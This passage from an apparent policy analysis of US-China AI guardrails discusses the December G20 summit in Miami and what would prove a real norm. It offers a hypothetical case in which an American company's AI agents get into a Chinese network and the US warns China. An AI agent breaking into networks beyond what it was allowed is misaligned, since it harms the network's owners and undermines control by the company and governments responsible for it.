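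The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where observers expect Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of 2026. Other countries will probably have little part in whatever the two agree. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Patrick reported in July that it had stripped down the agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). A written version of the "joint guardrails", published in both capitals, would improve two or three of the scores.

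A first real alert would be better evidence that a norm has been adopted than another summit declaration, because an insincere government would keep quiet. For example, if an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese network and the US government warned China before Chinese defenders noticed, it would be admitting a failure, exposing one of its own companies and giving its rival a grievance.
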